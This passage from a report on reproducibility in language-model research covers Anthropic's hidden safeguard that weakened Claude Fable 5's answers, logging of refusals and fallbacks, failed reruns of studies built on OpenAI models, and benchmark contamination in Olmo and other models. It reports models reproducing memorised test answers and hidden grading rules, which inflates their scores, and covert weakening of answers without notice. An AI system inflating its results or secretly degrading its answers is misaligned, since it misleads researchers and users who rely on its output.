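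Other critics opposed the restriction even if users could see it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own AI research while denying others the same use, which would advance the technology and increase Anthropic's lead. He proposed that the leading lab instead give up this use while everyone else kept access. Howard thought this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but another lab could still use the leader's model to overtake it. His complaint about unequal treatment is stronger, because Anthropic said it was worried about the overall pace of AI development, and its own research contributes to that pace.

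Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease could also lose help. He argued that concentrating these capabilities in a few companies slows science. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes his posts. Willison welcomed Anthropic's move to stop hiding the limits but wanted it to drop this category of refusals entirely.

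The reversal addressed only the first group of objections, but for research the concealment was the more serious problem. A team that gets a refusal knows it has no result and can use another model or report the gap, but if it gets a weakened answer, it may publish the result because it looks valid.

### How 0.03% of traffic can spoil a whole study

A provider's average across all traffic tells a researcher very little about one study. Suppose a model solves a share *a* of a benchmark's tasks. A hidden safeguard flags a share *f* of them and reduces the success rate on those tasks to *b*. The score is then

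score = (1 − f)·a + f·b

In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 AI engineering tasks, the model would normally solve 80%. The safeguard flags 60 tasks (30%), and success on them falls to 40%, so the overall score is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%. Every response carries the same model name, so researchers can't tell from the data that 60 of them came from a weakened system. A rival model that solves 75% of the tasks would appear to be seven points better, though it is actually five points worse. If the researchers compared types of task, they might also conclude that the model was poor at training infrastructure. Repeating the test would make the score more precise but would not correct it.

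Anthropic's figures show that a flagged share of 30% is possible for the affected organisations. Flagged requests made up 0.03% of all traffic, which would be 30% of these organisations' traffic if the affected 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic and all the flagged requests. They probably used the service more than the average customer, which would make the share smaller, such as 3% at ten times the average. Even so, a benchmark on AI engineering could contain a far higher share of flagged requests than the same organisation's everyday work.

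On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks in a command-line environment, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a visible safeguard stopped the model and Opus 4.8 finished the task. If this explains the whole 3.7-point difference, it lowered the success rate on the affected attempts by about 18 points. Anthropic could report the cause because it had a record of each fallback. If the safeguard had been hidden, outsiders would have seen only the lower score.

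They would have had trouble discovering the cause themselves. Monitoring methods such as sending the letter "x" every hour, as Chauvin and colleagues did, would not have triggered the safeguard. The safeguard had also been active since the model's release, so there were no earlier answers to compare. A comparison with Mythos 5 might have worked, but only vetted partners had access to it. Anthropic says early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. It does not report this problem in the launched version, but an outsider who saw such failures would naturally have blamed the model.

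Anthropic updated the system card on 11 June to describe the new, visible safeguard, one day before the export-control order that took Fable 5 offline. It had promised the change "starting this week" but had not given a time. Researchers who tested the model on AI engineering between 9 and 11 June should therefore repeat those tests before relying on the results.

### What researchers need to log

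The remedy differs between the Claude apps and the API. In the apps, Opus answers a flagged request by default, with a notice and a label showing which model responded. The rest of the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason. For AI development, that reason is the category "frontier_llm", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. API customers can also request an automatic fallback to another model.

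These signals help only researchers whose software reads them. A blocked request comes back as a successful response with no text, so a program that looks only for errors will miss it. The table shows how the treatment of the 60 flagged tasks changes the result of the invented benchmark, assuming the fallback model would solve 60% of them.

| Treatment of the 60 flagged tasks | Reported score | Evidence in the data |
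|---|---|---|
| Hidden weakening | 68% | None |
| Blocked, and counted as wrong answers | 56% | A refusal and its category |
| Answered by a fallback model | 74% | The name of the other model |
| Blocked, and reported separately | 80% on 140 tasks; no result for 60 | A refusal and its category |

The last treatment describes Fable 5 most accurately. To compare it with other models, the researchers should score every model on the same 140 tasks, because the flagged tasks may be unusually hard. A study of what customers receive could use the fallback score instead, if it names both models.

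Automatic fallback can mix two models in less obvious ways. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation directly to the second model, without the usual marker of a handover. If a classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the second model continues the first model's text. Researchers can avoid both problems by leaving automatic fallback off. Whether it is on or off, they should save the following information for each request.

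| Information to save | Reason |
|---|---|
| The model requested and the "model" field in the response | Shows which model gave the final answer |
| stop_reason | The value "refusal" identifies a blocked request |
| stop_details.category | Gives the reason for the block, though it is sometimes empty |
| Any fallback block in the answer | Marks where one model took over from another |
| usage.iterations | Lists every attempt, and reveals fallbacks that have no marker |
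| The fallback settings | Anthropic's default choice of fallback model can change |
| The full input, with date and time | The classifiers also check files and search results, and Anthropic updates them |

Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes a classifier's block from a refusal by the model itself, but the API reports both as "refusal". Without the category, a study of how often a model refuses requests could count the two together. Anthropic also charges for a block in the AI development category even when the model has produced no output.

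The record still doesn't show which version of the classifier was running. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates an update to the biology classifier to 6 August, so a team that repeated a biology test after that date could see different tasks blocked even though the model's weights were the same. Anthropic could add a classifier version number to each response, which would let researchers distinguish a change in the safeguards from a change in the model and would reveal little about how to evade the classifier.

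A complete list of safeguards for each model would help too. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model released in November, mentions safeguards only for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, so researchers cannot tell from it whether the limit on AI development still applies. The list would need to include only the subjects each safeguard covers, how it affects the answer, and when it started and changed, not the wording that triggers a block.

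### How completely providers publish system prompts

System prompts also affect answers without the user seeing them. Anthropic is unusually open about its own, and publishes the main prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, with dates and earlier versions. The entry for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, the day of release, and the entry for Claude Opus 5 is dated 9 November. These prompts do not apply to API requests, for which customers write their own.

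Willison compared the system prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). The newer one had a long section against reproducing lyrics and an instruction to keep answers brief and give only a high-level summary unless the user asks for more. A researcher who found that Fable 5.1 wrote shorter explanations in the app could therefore suspect the prompt before concluding that the model had changed. Anthropic also changes prompts between model releases, and it updated Claude Opus 4's prompt twice without giving the model a new version number.

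The archive is incomplete. Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, and the published prompts leave out instructions that its software adds for tools and features. Willison noticed the missing instructions when Fable 5.1 described detailed rules for ending a conversation that were not in its published prompt. The model attributed such rules to separate blocks of text for web search, memory and other features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one fits the gap in the published text. The omission of Claude Code's prompt is particularly important because one line in it contributed to the complaints of spring 2026.

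Other providers have published less or started later. xAI began posting Grok's system prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after an altered prompt caused one of that year's incidents. In 2025, OpenAI and Google published no comparable archive for ChatGPT or Gemini, and outsiders relied mostly on prompts that users had extracted from the models. These extracts may be incomplete or wrong.

Publishing a system prompt takes almost no effort, and keeping it secret protects little because users can often extract it anyway. A provider might reasonably withhold a line that would help people evade a safeguard, as long as it shows where it has removed text. But even a complete archive of system prompts would not have revealed Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Steering vectors and additional weights do not appear in any prompt, and a prompt modified only for flagged requests would differ from the published one.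 Researchers need the notice attached to each answer as well as the standard instructions.

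## Attempts to rerun published studies that used OpenAI models

Researchers sometimes cannot repeat a published result because of its authors rather than the model provider. The authors may have released no code or never said which model they used. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from software engineering, where researchers test language models on writing, translating and checking computer code. It suggests that authors cause most of the failures in the first year or so after publication. Providers matter more for the few studies whose authors released everything, and their share of the failures grows as they retire more models.

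### From 69 papers to five working programs

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to rerun recent studies that used OpenAI's models. They collected 85 papers with language-model experiments from two leading 2024 conferences, 78 from ICSE and seven from ASE. They chose the ASE papers because the conference had given each one a badge for its published code or data, which, if anything, should have made the sample easier to rerun.

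| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Experiments with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Code and data looked complete | 18 |
| Code ran | 5 |
| All results reproduced | 0 |

The team had to rule out most of the 85 papers before sending any requests to OpenAI. Thirty-five came with no code or data, and another 15 came with packages too incomplete to repair. Eight papers identified their model only as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". Fifty reported their prompts, and 29 reported the temperature.

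For the studies that seemed complete, the team rebuilt the software in containers, which are sealed environments that behave the same way on different computers. They repaired faults when they could without changing the experiment. They then ran each working study up to 30 times, or until it had cost $500, and checked whether the published figures lay within the range that covered 95% of their own results. They did not ask the original authors for help, because they wanted an independent test. The original authors might have supplied some of the missing files, so the results reflect only what an outsider can do with the public material.

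Money was a small obstacle. The five reruns cost about $590 in total, and the most expensive accounted for $450 of that.

### What the five reruns found

The table gives one result from each study as an example.

| Task | Published | Reruns (95% range) | Original model version | Figures within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python code into other languages | 79.9% correct | 45.6–55.3% | Not stated | None |
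| Summarising Python code | Score of 16.38 | 14.5–15.5 | Not stated | None |
| Writing search patterns from descriptions | Score of 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 | Stated in the paper, missing from the code | 5 of 26 |
| Finding security flaws | Precision of 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Not stated | About two thirds |
| Sorting entries in computer logs | Score of 0.881 | 0.896–0.902 | Fixed in the code | 25 of 32 |

Chance cannot explain the gap in the translation study, where the best of 15 runs reached only 56%. The original authors had written "GPT-4" without a version, so Angermeir and colleagues used the June 2023 snapshot. In Chen, Zaharia and Zou's programming test, that snapshot added formatting marks that made working code fail. A similar formatting problem might explain part of the gap, but Angermeir's team did not test for it.

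The summarising study's finding changed when it was rerun. The original authors had proposed adding certain information about the code to the prompt. In the reruns, this still helped slightly with Java but made the summaries of Python and PHP worse. The team could not repeat most of the original experiments because those had used code-davinci-002, the Codex version that OpenAI withdrew.

The paper on search patterns named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but its code did not, and the team ran a later one. The low score therefore comes from comparing two different models and is weak evidence of whether the original result was right. The log study is the only one of the five for which the team clearly had the original version, and its results came closest to the original ones. The replication paper's summary table also lists a fixed version for the summarising study, but its text says that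 neither that study's paper nor its code gave one. One study is too few to prove that fixing the version helps, and Angermeir and colleagues found no feature that was reliably associated with success.

Their test is also easier to pass when results vary widely between runs. In the security study, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs with one prompt, so almost any published figure in between would have counted as reproduced. The log study's results hardly varied, and some of its figures failed the test though they were off by less than 0.02. Even with an unchanged model, about one figure in twenty would fall outside the range by chance. In the search-pattern study, that would be one or two of the 26 figures, but 21 fell outside the range.

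### Which failures a provider could have prevented

Angermeir and colleagues list the problems they found in each of the 18 studies that had seemed complete. Retired models were a problem in five of them, although they write "at least four" in the text. Two of the five still ran in part. Of the other three, one also had faulty code, one had faulty code and conflicting software libraries, and one depended on an outside service that had since changed or closed. Retired models were not among the problems listed for the other ten studies that would not run. If OpenAI had kept every old model available, at most three of the 13 failed studies could have run, and only if the team had also solved their other problems.

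| Cause | Evidence from the 2024 papers | Who could cure it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or broken code, data or prompts | 50 of 85 had no usable package | Authors; journals and conferences, by requiring and testing it |
| Unreported versions and settings | 10 of the 18 packages gave no exact version | Authors; a provider can help by giving every model a permanent, dated name |
| Retired models | 5 of the 18 | The provider |
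| Random variation | Precision between 50% and 82% in one study | Authors, by repeating runs; a provider can reduce it |

Conferences have not yet solved the problem of incomplete or broken packages. About a year after ICSE and ASE certified some of these packages as reusable, half of the certified ones were incomplete, did not work or lacked instructions. Most authors had not changed their packages since certification, so either the reviewers had missed the faults or the software the packages depend on had changed. Angermeir and colleagues suggest an automatic check before human review and a list of every software component.

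Providers account for a larger share of failed reruns as time passes, because they may withdraw a model at any point after a study is published, whereas any files missing from the study's materials are missing from the first day. OpenAI listed the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 for shutdown in October 2026. Once it is shut down, no one can repeat the team's translation test, even with a perfect copy of the team's software.

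The models used in newer studies can become unavailable much sooner. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is a research team's audit of its own work. Four of the eight model variants the team had measured were unavailable a month later, as were 10 of the 15 models it had originally named. In medicine, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review of more than 4,600 studies in which OpenAI's models made up about 66% of those tested. OpenAI's retirement schedule therefore affects a large part of that literature.

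Notice of a snapshot's end date helps researchers who are already at work. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) repeated an earlier study that had used a snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and completed those runs before the snapshot's end date. It still reports problems with missing experimental details and high costs.

### A survey of 640 papers

Angermeir and colleagues studied one year of papers and one provider. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, looked at 640 papers from 2020 to 2025. They read each paper and opened its code and data, but did not rerun the experiments. They recorded faults in seven categories, which they call "reproducibility smells".

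| Category | Examples | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Access and legal | No licence; a restricted model or dataset | 35.9% |
| Code and execution | No code; missing scripts; dead links | 35.5% |
| Versioning | No exact version of a model, dataset or library | 32.2% |
| Environment and tooling | No list of required software or hardware | 21.1% |
| Model | No weights, prompts or settings | 9.2% |
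| Data | Missing or poorly described datasets | 8.0% |
| Documentation | No usable instructions | 3.6% |

Only 13.3% of the papers had no fault. The share with code faults fell from 44.1% in 2023 to 22.8% in 2024, then rose to 31.4% in 2025. Versioning faults rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 40.8% in 2025. Access faults rose from 28.7% in 2023 to 49.6% in 2024, then fell to 40.2%.

Siddiq and colleagues attribute the rise in these two categories to closed models. That is plausible, but their figures cannot show it, because the categories mix faults that providers control with faults that they don't. Even if the model is open, a missing licence counts as an access fault, and failing to fix the version of a Python library counts as a versioning fault. Better sharing could also raise both counts, since a paper with no code has no library versions to check. The earlier papers also came from many journals,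 conferences and preprint sites, while those added for 2024 and 2025 came from three top conferences that review published code. This change in the sample may explain some of the improvement in code.

The figure for model faults is probably too low. The survey assigns 59 papers to this category, which includes missing prompts, but it also counts 199 papers that did not give their exact prompt templates. A separate count of unversioned models would show far better how much of the problem comes from the way commercial models are named and updated. Siddiq and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could make this count.

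### What guidelines ask authors to report

Researchers have responded with reporting rules. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, written by 22 researchers, requires authors to report the model version, settings and date, and to publish all their prompts unless confidentiality prevents it. It recommends that they also report default settings and the "fingerprint" that OpenAI has returned to identify its server configuration. A different fingerprint can show that the configuration has changed, but researchers can't request an earlier configuration.

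The guidelines advise reviewers to treat a missing model version as a minor correction, and rarely as a reason to reject a paper. This is reasonable if the authors still know which version they used. If they called the model by an alias and kept no record of the version, they may be unable to make the correction.

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (July 2026), has a shorter list of 14 items, down from 29 at the start. In the final round, 80 experts voted on which items to keep, and each item needed two thirds of the vote. The experts had repeatedly asked for a short list because they worried a long one would be a burden. One item that fell short, and is now optional, is reporting whether the test material might have been in the model's training data.

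Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's guidance for political and social science goes further in some respects. They also want authors to release their labelled texts, the final version of any model they trained themselves, and the codebook human coders used to label the texts. Readers can compare the codebook with the prompt to see how the authors adapted the human coders' instructions for the model.

An honest author may still leave gaps on these forms, because only the provider of a closed model can supply some of the information. The next table separates those items from the ones the author knows. Its items come mainly from *GUIDE-LLM*, the behavioural scientists' checklist.

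| Item | The author can report | Only the provider can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, size and version (B.1) | The name requested and the date | The size, and the snapshot behind an alias on that date |
| Access (B.2) | API or website | How the service routed the request |
| Settings (B.3) | The values that the author chose | Fixed or hidden values, and numerical precision |
| Customisation (B.4) | The author's own tools and fine-tuning | Filters and other safety mechanisms |
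| Memory (B.5) | Whether it was switched on | What the product stored and reused |
| System-wide instructions (C.2) | The author's own instructions | The provider's system prompt |
| Training-data leakage (optional) | Tests for memorised material | What the training data contained |
| Hardware (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera) | The author's own computers | The servers that ran the model |

Feuerriegel and colleagues recognise the difficulty, and point out that developers have no obligation to disclose changes to a commercial model.

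*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether explanations written by a language model help people understand charts about AI systems. In the completed checklist, the authors listed the model for their validation study as "chatgpt-4o-latest, March 27, 2025 snapshot" and the period of access as March to June. They supplied everything the form asks for, but the model name is an alias, and the period includes the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and reversed in April. Neither is a problem if the authors generated all their explanations on one day, but readers cannot tell from the entry whether they did.

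A provider could answer most of these questions on one public page per snapshot, which authors could cite. The provider would have a commercial reason to leave out the model's size and hardware, but the fixed settings, the system prompt and the dates when an alias switched to a new snapshot are much less sensitive.

### Whether open-weight models would have prevented the failures

Some researchers think that academics should use open-weight models instead of waiting for providers. The political scientist Arthur Spirling has argued for this since 2023. With Christopher Barrie and Alexis Palmer, he repeated labelling tasks over several months. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the language models' results varied more from run to run than those of human crowd workers, except for a Llama model on the researchers' own computer, which varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera consider the comparison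 with people unfair because it set several models against a single pool of workers. Even without that comparison, the local model varied less than the commercial ones, which supports Spirling's case.

Open weights would have done little for most of the papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined, because a downloadable model does not supply missing scripts or identify the model used when authors wrote only "LLM". For the five studies that ran, open weights could have made a large difference. With the original model file, the team could have found out whether the translation score of 79.9% was wrong or the model had changed.

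Running an open model also takes computing equipment. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) used a language model to check tens of thousands of papers for shared code and data. The researchers excluded three open-weight models because the team had too few graphics processors to finish in a reasonable time, and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Renting a hosted copy of an open model avoids this problem, but the host can withdraw it. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, the models that were no longer available included some from DeepSeek and Zhipu, which usually release their models' weights.

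A repeatable result may also be wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used five models, three of them open-weight, to label tweets by members of the US Congress as civil or uncivil, with two kinds of prompt for each model. They then estimated how much more uncivil Republicans were than Democrats. The estimate was negative with labels from human coders, but with uncorrected model labels it was positive in all ten cases and statistically significant in eight. Rerunning the open models would probably have produced the same wrong sign. Correcting the labels against a random sample coded by hand removed the error for every model. Combining the three open models then gave a more precise estimate than the best single model, with an error range 23% narrower when people had labelled a tenth of the tweets.

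The software-engineering guidelines recommend that authors who study a commercial model also run an open one where feasible, so that others can repeat at least part of the work. This compromise fits the evidence better than a general switch to open models. Half of the 85 papers from 2024 did not include an open model for comparison. Other researchers can also add a comparison later. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) repeated a study that had relied on three GPT snapshots due for shutdown that year, then tried the same method on other model families to see whether the findings depended on GPT-4.

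Publishing a model's raw answers lets readers check a study's analysis without rerunning the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, released every stored measurement, so readers can recalculate all the tables and figures without contacting a provider. This would expose an error in the statistics, but readers still need access to the closed models to find out whether the models would give the same answers again.

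## Olmo and other fully open models, and what published training data lets researchers test

A study that others can repeat exactly may still be wrong if the model saw the test questions during training. This problem, called contamination, gives a model credit for remembering answers it was supposed to work out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four common causes. Software that collects web pages for training may pick up the test files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Fine-tuning data may include similar questions, and some developers add test items on purpose to raise a score.

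Outsiders can search a model's training data for the questions only if the data is public, as it is for fully open models such as the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle.

### How contamination raises a score

The score is a weighted average, as it was with Fable 5's hidden safeguard, but leaked questions raise it instead of lowering it. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 200 of them leaked, and the model could have solved 60% of either group without help. If it gets 95% of the leaked questions right, its score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%, which is higher than that of a rival that solves 64% without having seen any of the questions. A researcher who knew which questions had leaked could leave them out and recover the 60%. Counting them all as wrong would give 48%, which is too low because the model could have solved 120 of the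 200 without the leak.

Researchers need experiments to measure how much seeing a test question in training raises a model's accuracy, because a model may still answer a question it has seen incorrectly. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible values for a missing detail and no clue to the right one. Singh trained one copy of a model on the answers to half the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half, so that each task could be compared between a copy that had seen its answer and one that had not. Across two models and two programming languages, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and by 2.8 to 10.3 points after Singh reworded or restructured the tasks. These figures cannot be used to correct scores on other tests, because the unexposed copies could only guess, and scored about 25%, whereas a model may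 be able to answer an ordinary test question without having seen it.

### Test questions that researchers gave to ChatGPT

Researchers may have contaminated some closed models themselves. In early 2023, many evaluated ChatGPT by entering test questions on its website, and OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what people typed there. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, estimated how much test material OpenAI had received this way. They collected 255 papers from the first year of ChatGPT and kept the 212 that had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They checked whether each team had used the website or the API, because the policy excluded API data from training.

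In ninety papers (42%), researchers had used the website. They had sent OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets in total, including more than 95% of the material in roughly half of the datasets. Some had included the correct answers, either as examples or so that ChatGPT could grade other answers. Most of these papers appeared before OpenAI opened the ChatGPT API on 1 March 2023.

The count shows what OpenAI could have trained on, which may be more than it did train on. Balloccu and colleagues also assumed that a team had sent a whole dataset unless its paper mentioned a smaller sample. On the other hand, they could not count unpublished experiments, and before March 2023 OpenAI's policy also allowed training on API data. Only OpenAI can say which of these samples entered a later model. It could at least publish whether each snapshot's training data included user conversations,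 and from which months.

### Evidence from 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to contamination in every model the company examined.

To look for contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description and official solution of each problem. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details. One AI judge graded the answers, another checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away, and staff read the strongest cases. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. According to OpenAI, Gemini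 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its fix when given only the task's identification code.

Nobody could guess such details, so this is strong evidence that the models had seen those tasks. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included that setting, recalled from a later version of the software. But OpenAI does not report what share of the 500 problems each model had memorized, so readers cannot estimate how much contamination raised the scores.

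Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, counted leaked questions in four open-weight base models, which are models not yet trained to chat. They showed each model a few solved examples and a question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the answers. One question included the original's misspelling, "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if its full text, any answer options and the reference answer all matched.

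By this measure, 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, had leaked into ERNIE's training data, compared with 9% for a similar model from DeepSeek. Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The table shows three of the tests, with the last column calculated from the published figures.

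| Test | Questions leaked | ERNIE's score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the questions it did not reproduce. Exposure may have added little to its scores, or its training data may have included the remaining questions too. The weights are public, but researchers would need the training data to tell which is true.

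Contamination can also involve the hidden rules used to grade an answer. In the same study, Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, worked through 63 tasks from the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0 and referred to rules that appeared only in the hidden tests in nine of them. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in one. An AI judge made these counts from a single attempt at each task, so the exact numbers are uncertain. When asked to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a tune, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked but the task had never mentioned, which is hard to explain without contamination.

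### What Ai2 and other open developers publish

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of Ai2's recent releases, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ai2 published the roughly 6 trillion tokens of text used in pretraining, the larger pool from which it selected them, and the data for every later stage. It also released checkpoints from each stage, training logs, its tool for removing test questions, and the code for preparing data, training and evaluation. Researchers with less equipment can use a sample of 150 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour, so few universities could repeat the whole process.

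The training for the newest Olmo release takes much less computing power to repeat. On 30 November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, all trained by the same method. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight processors. Ai2 released the models' data, code and evaluation results, along with 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. Researchers can run the same test on successive checkpoints to see when an ability appears, or restart training from one of them with different data. A trend line through the scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points.

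Olmicro follows the example of Pythia, a 2023 series of models that researchers have used widely to study how models memorise text and acquire abilities. Pythia is now out of date for many questions. According to Ai2, its largest model scores about as well as random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so researchers cannot use its checkpoints to study how a model learns to pass such an exam.

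The Swiss model Apertus, with 70 billion weights in its largest version, also comes with its training data. Ettinger and colleagues found that Apertus scored 70% on MMLU, while Olmo 3.1, an updated model that reasons before answering, scored 86%. Apertus is still useful as a second case, because a pattern that appears in both models is less likely to come from one team's choice of data.

### Searching Olmo's training data for test questions

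In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for test questions, including reworded versions. They call a training text a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the problem in the text is enough to solve the test question. Searching for exact wording misses these duplicates. Asking the model to recite the test usually misses them too, because the model was not trained on the original wording.

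The team took all the data that Ai2 had used to fine-tune one version of Olmo 3 and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A separate model turned each passage, and each test question, into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers then compared each question *u* with each passage *v* by their cosine similarity:

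similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For example, the lists (1, 2) and (2, 3) have a similarity of 8/√65, or about 0.99, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a similarity of 0.

Similar passages are not always duplicates, so an AI judge read the closest matches for each question in two programming tests, MBPP and CodeForces. It read 100 matches per question from each of five datasets. The researchers labelled 190 pairs themselves and found that the judge had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. That error rate is serious because one false match among hundreds is enough to make a question look contaminated, so a stronger model rechecked every pair the first judge had accepted. The recheck seems to have helped, since about a quarter of the CodeForces questions ended up with no duplicates.

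The search found semantic duplicates of 76% of the CodeForces questions and all of the MBPP questions. It also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for the last stage of training. Ai2 had reported Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic and has since corrected the error. The score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, probably because of the copies, but the researchers did not retrain the model without them to check.

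Ai2 had tried to remove test questions from its data. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced Ai2's filter and several others that developers use, and the best of them removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates.

They then measured how duplicates affect a score, using a set of murder mysteries that had no duplicates in the Olmo data they searched. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 10,000 ordinary examples. For a second copy, they replaced 500 of these with new versions of half the mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the second copy scored 11.4 points higher than the first on the other half of the mysteries, which it had never seen in any form. Two Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points. Part of Olmo's gap arose because the first copy's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during training.

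Removing the leaked questions from a test may therefore leave a model's score too high, because the model has also learned how to handle the rest. The researchers believe that such gains mostly stay within one test, but their evidence is mixed. Olmo did not improve on a different set of detective stories, though it was close to guessing on that set to begin with. In another experiment, training on duplicates of MBPP questions raised its HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some of what it learned carried over to a different test.

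Whether all semantic duplicates should count as contamination is also debatable. One MBPP problem is to write a program that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise for beginners. A good MBPP score still shows that a model trained on many solutions can write common functions, which is useful. But it is poor evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems, which providers often want to claim.

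Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since they could find the duplicates only because Ai2 had published its data. They fear such a conclusion would discourage other developers from being open.

### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Researchers can also start from a model's answer and look for its sources. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that does this by searching trillions of training tokens. The tool splits an answer into tokens and uses a sorted index of the training data to find the longest exact match that starts at each word, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In one example, an answer about the singer Celine Dion shares several phrases with the training data, including "performing at a young age and gained".

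A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase from that document, but it may have learned it elsewhere. The tool also works less well on edited text. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), the tool often fails to find the source of longer passages of code after a programmer has renamed the variables, because each new name interrupts the match.

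### Datasheets and model cards

Providers that do not publish their data can still describe it. The two best-known formats are the datasheet, for datasets, and the model card, for models. Croissant, a newer format from the industry group MLCommons, describes datasets in a standard way that software can read, as Ai2's *Reproducibility Resources* explains.

| Format | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Datasheet | Who created the dataset and why; what it contains; how they collected, cleaned and labelled it; suitable uses; how they distribute and maintain it |
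| Model card | Who trained the model, and which version it is; intended uses; training and test data; results for different groups or conditions; known limitations |
| Croissant | The dataset's files, structure and the meaning of its fields, in machine-readable form |

A linguist could learn from either of the first two roughly how much of the training text is in Welsh, and a computer scientist could learn which tests the provider had tried to remove and how. A good description may be more convenient for such questions than several terabytes of text, but it can include only what the provider knows. Ai2 had apparently overlooked the ZebraLogic puzzles, so a datasheet from the time of release would not have mentioned them. Outsiders found the mistake by searching the data.

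The available records are often incomplete as well. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026) examined 2,214 papers about small open models and models adapted from others. About 91% gave at least one useful piece of information about the model's identity, origins or files. Only 18% gave both usable evidence of the source model and evidence of what the researchers had released. The study covers a particular group of models and did not check training data in detail, but it suggests that voluntary formats do little unless a journal, a model library or a customer insists on complete answers.

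### Limits of research on open models

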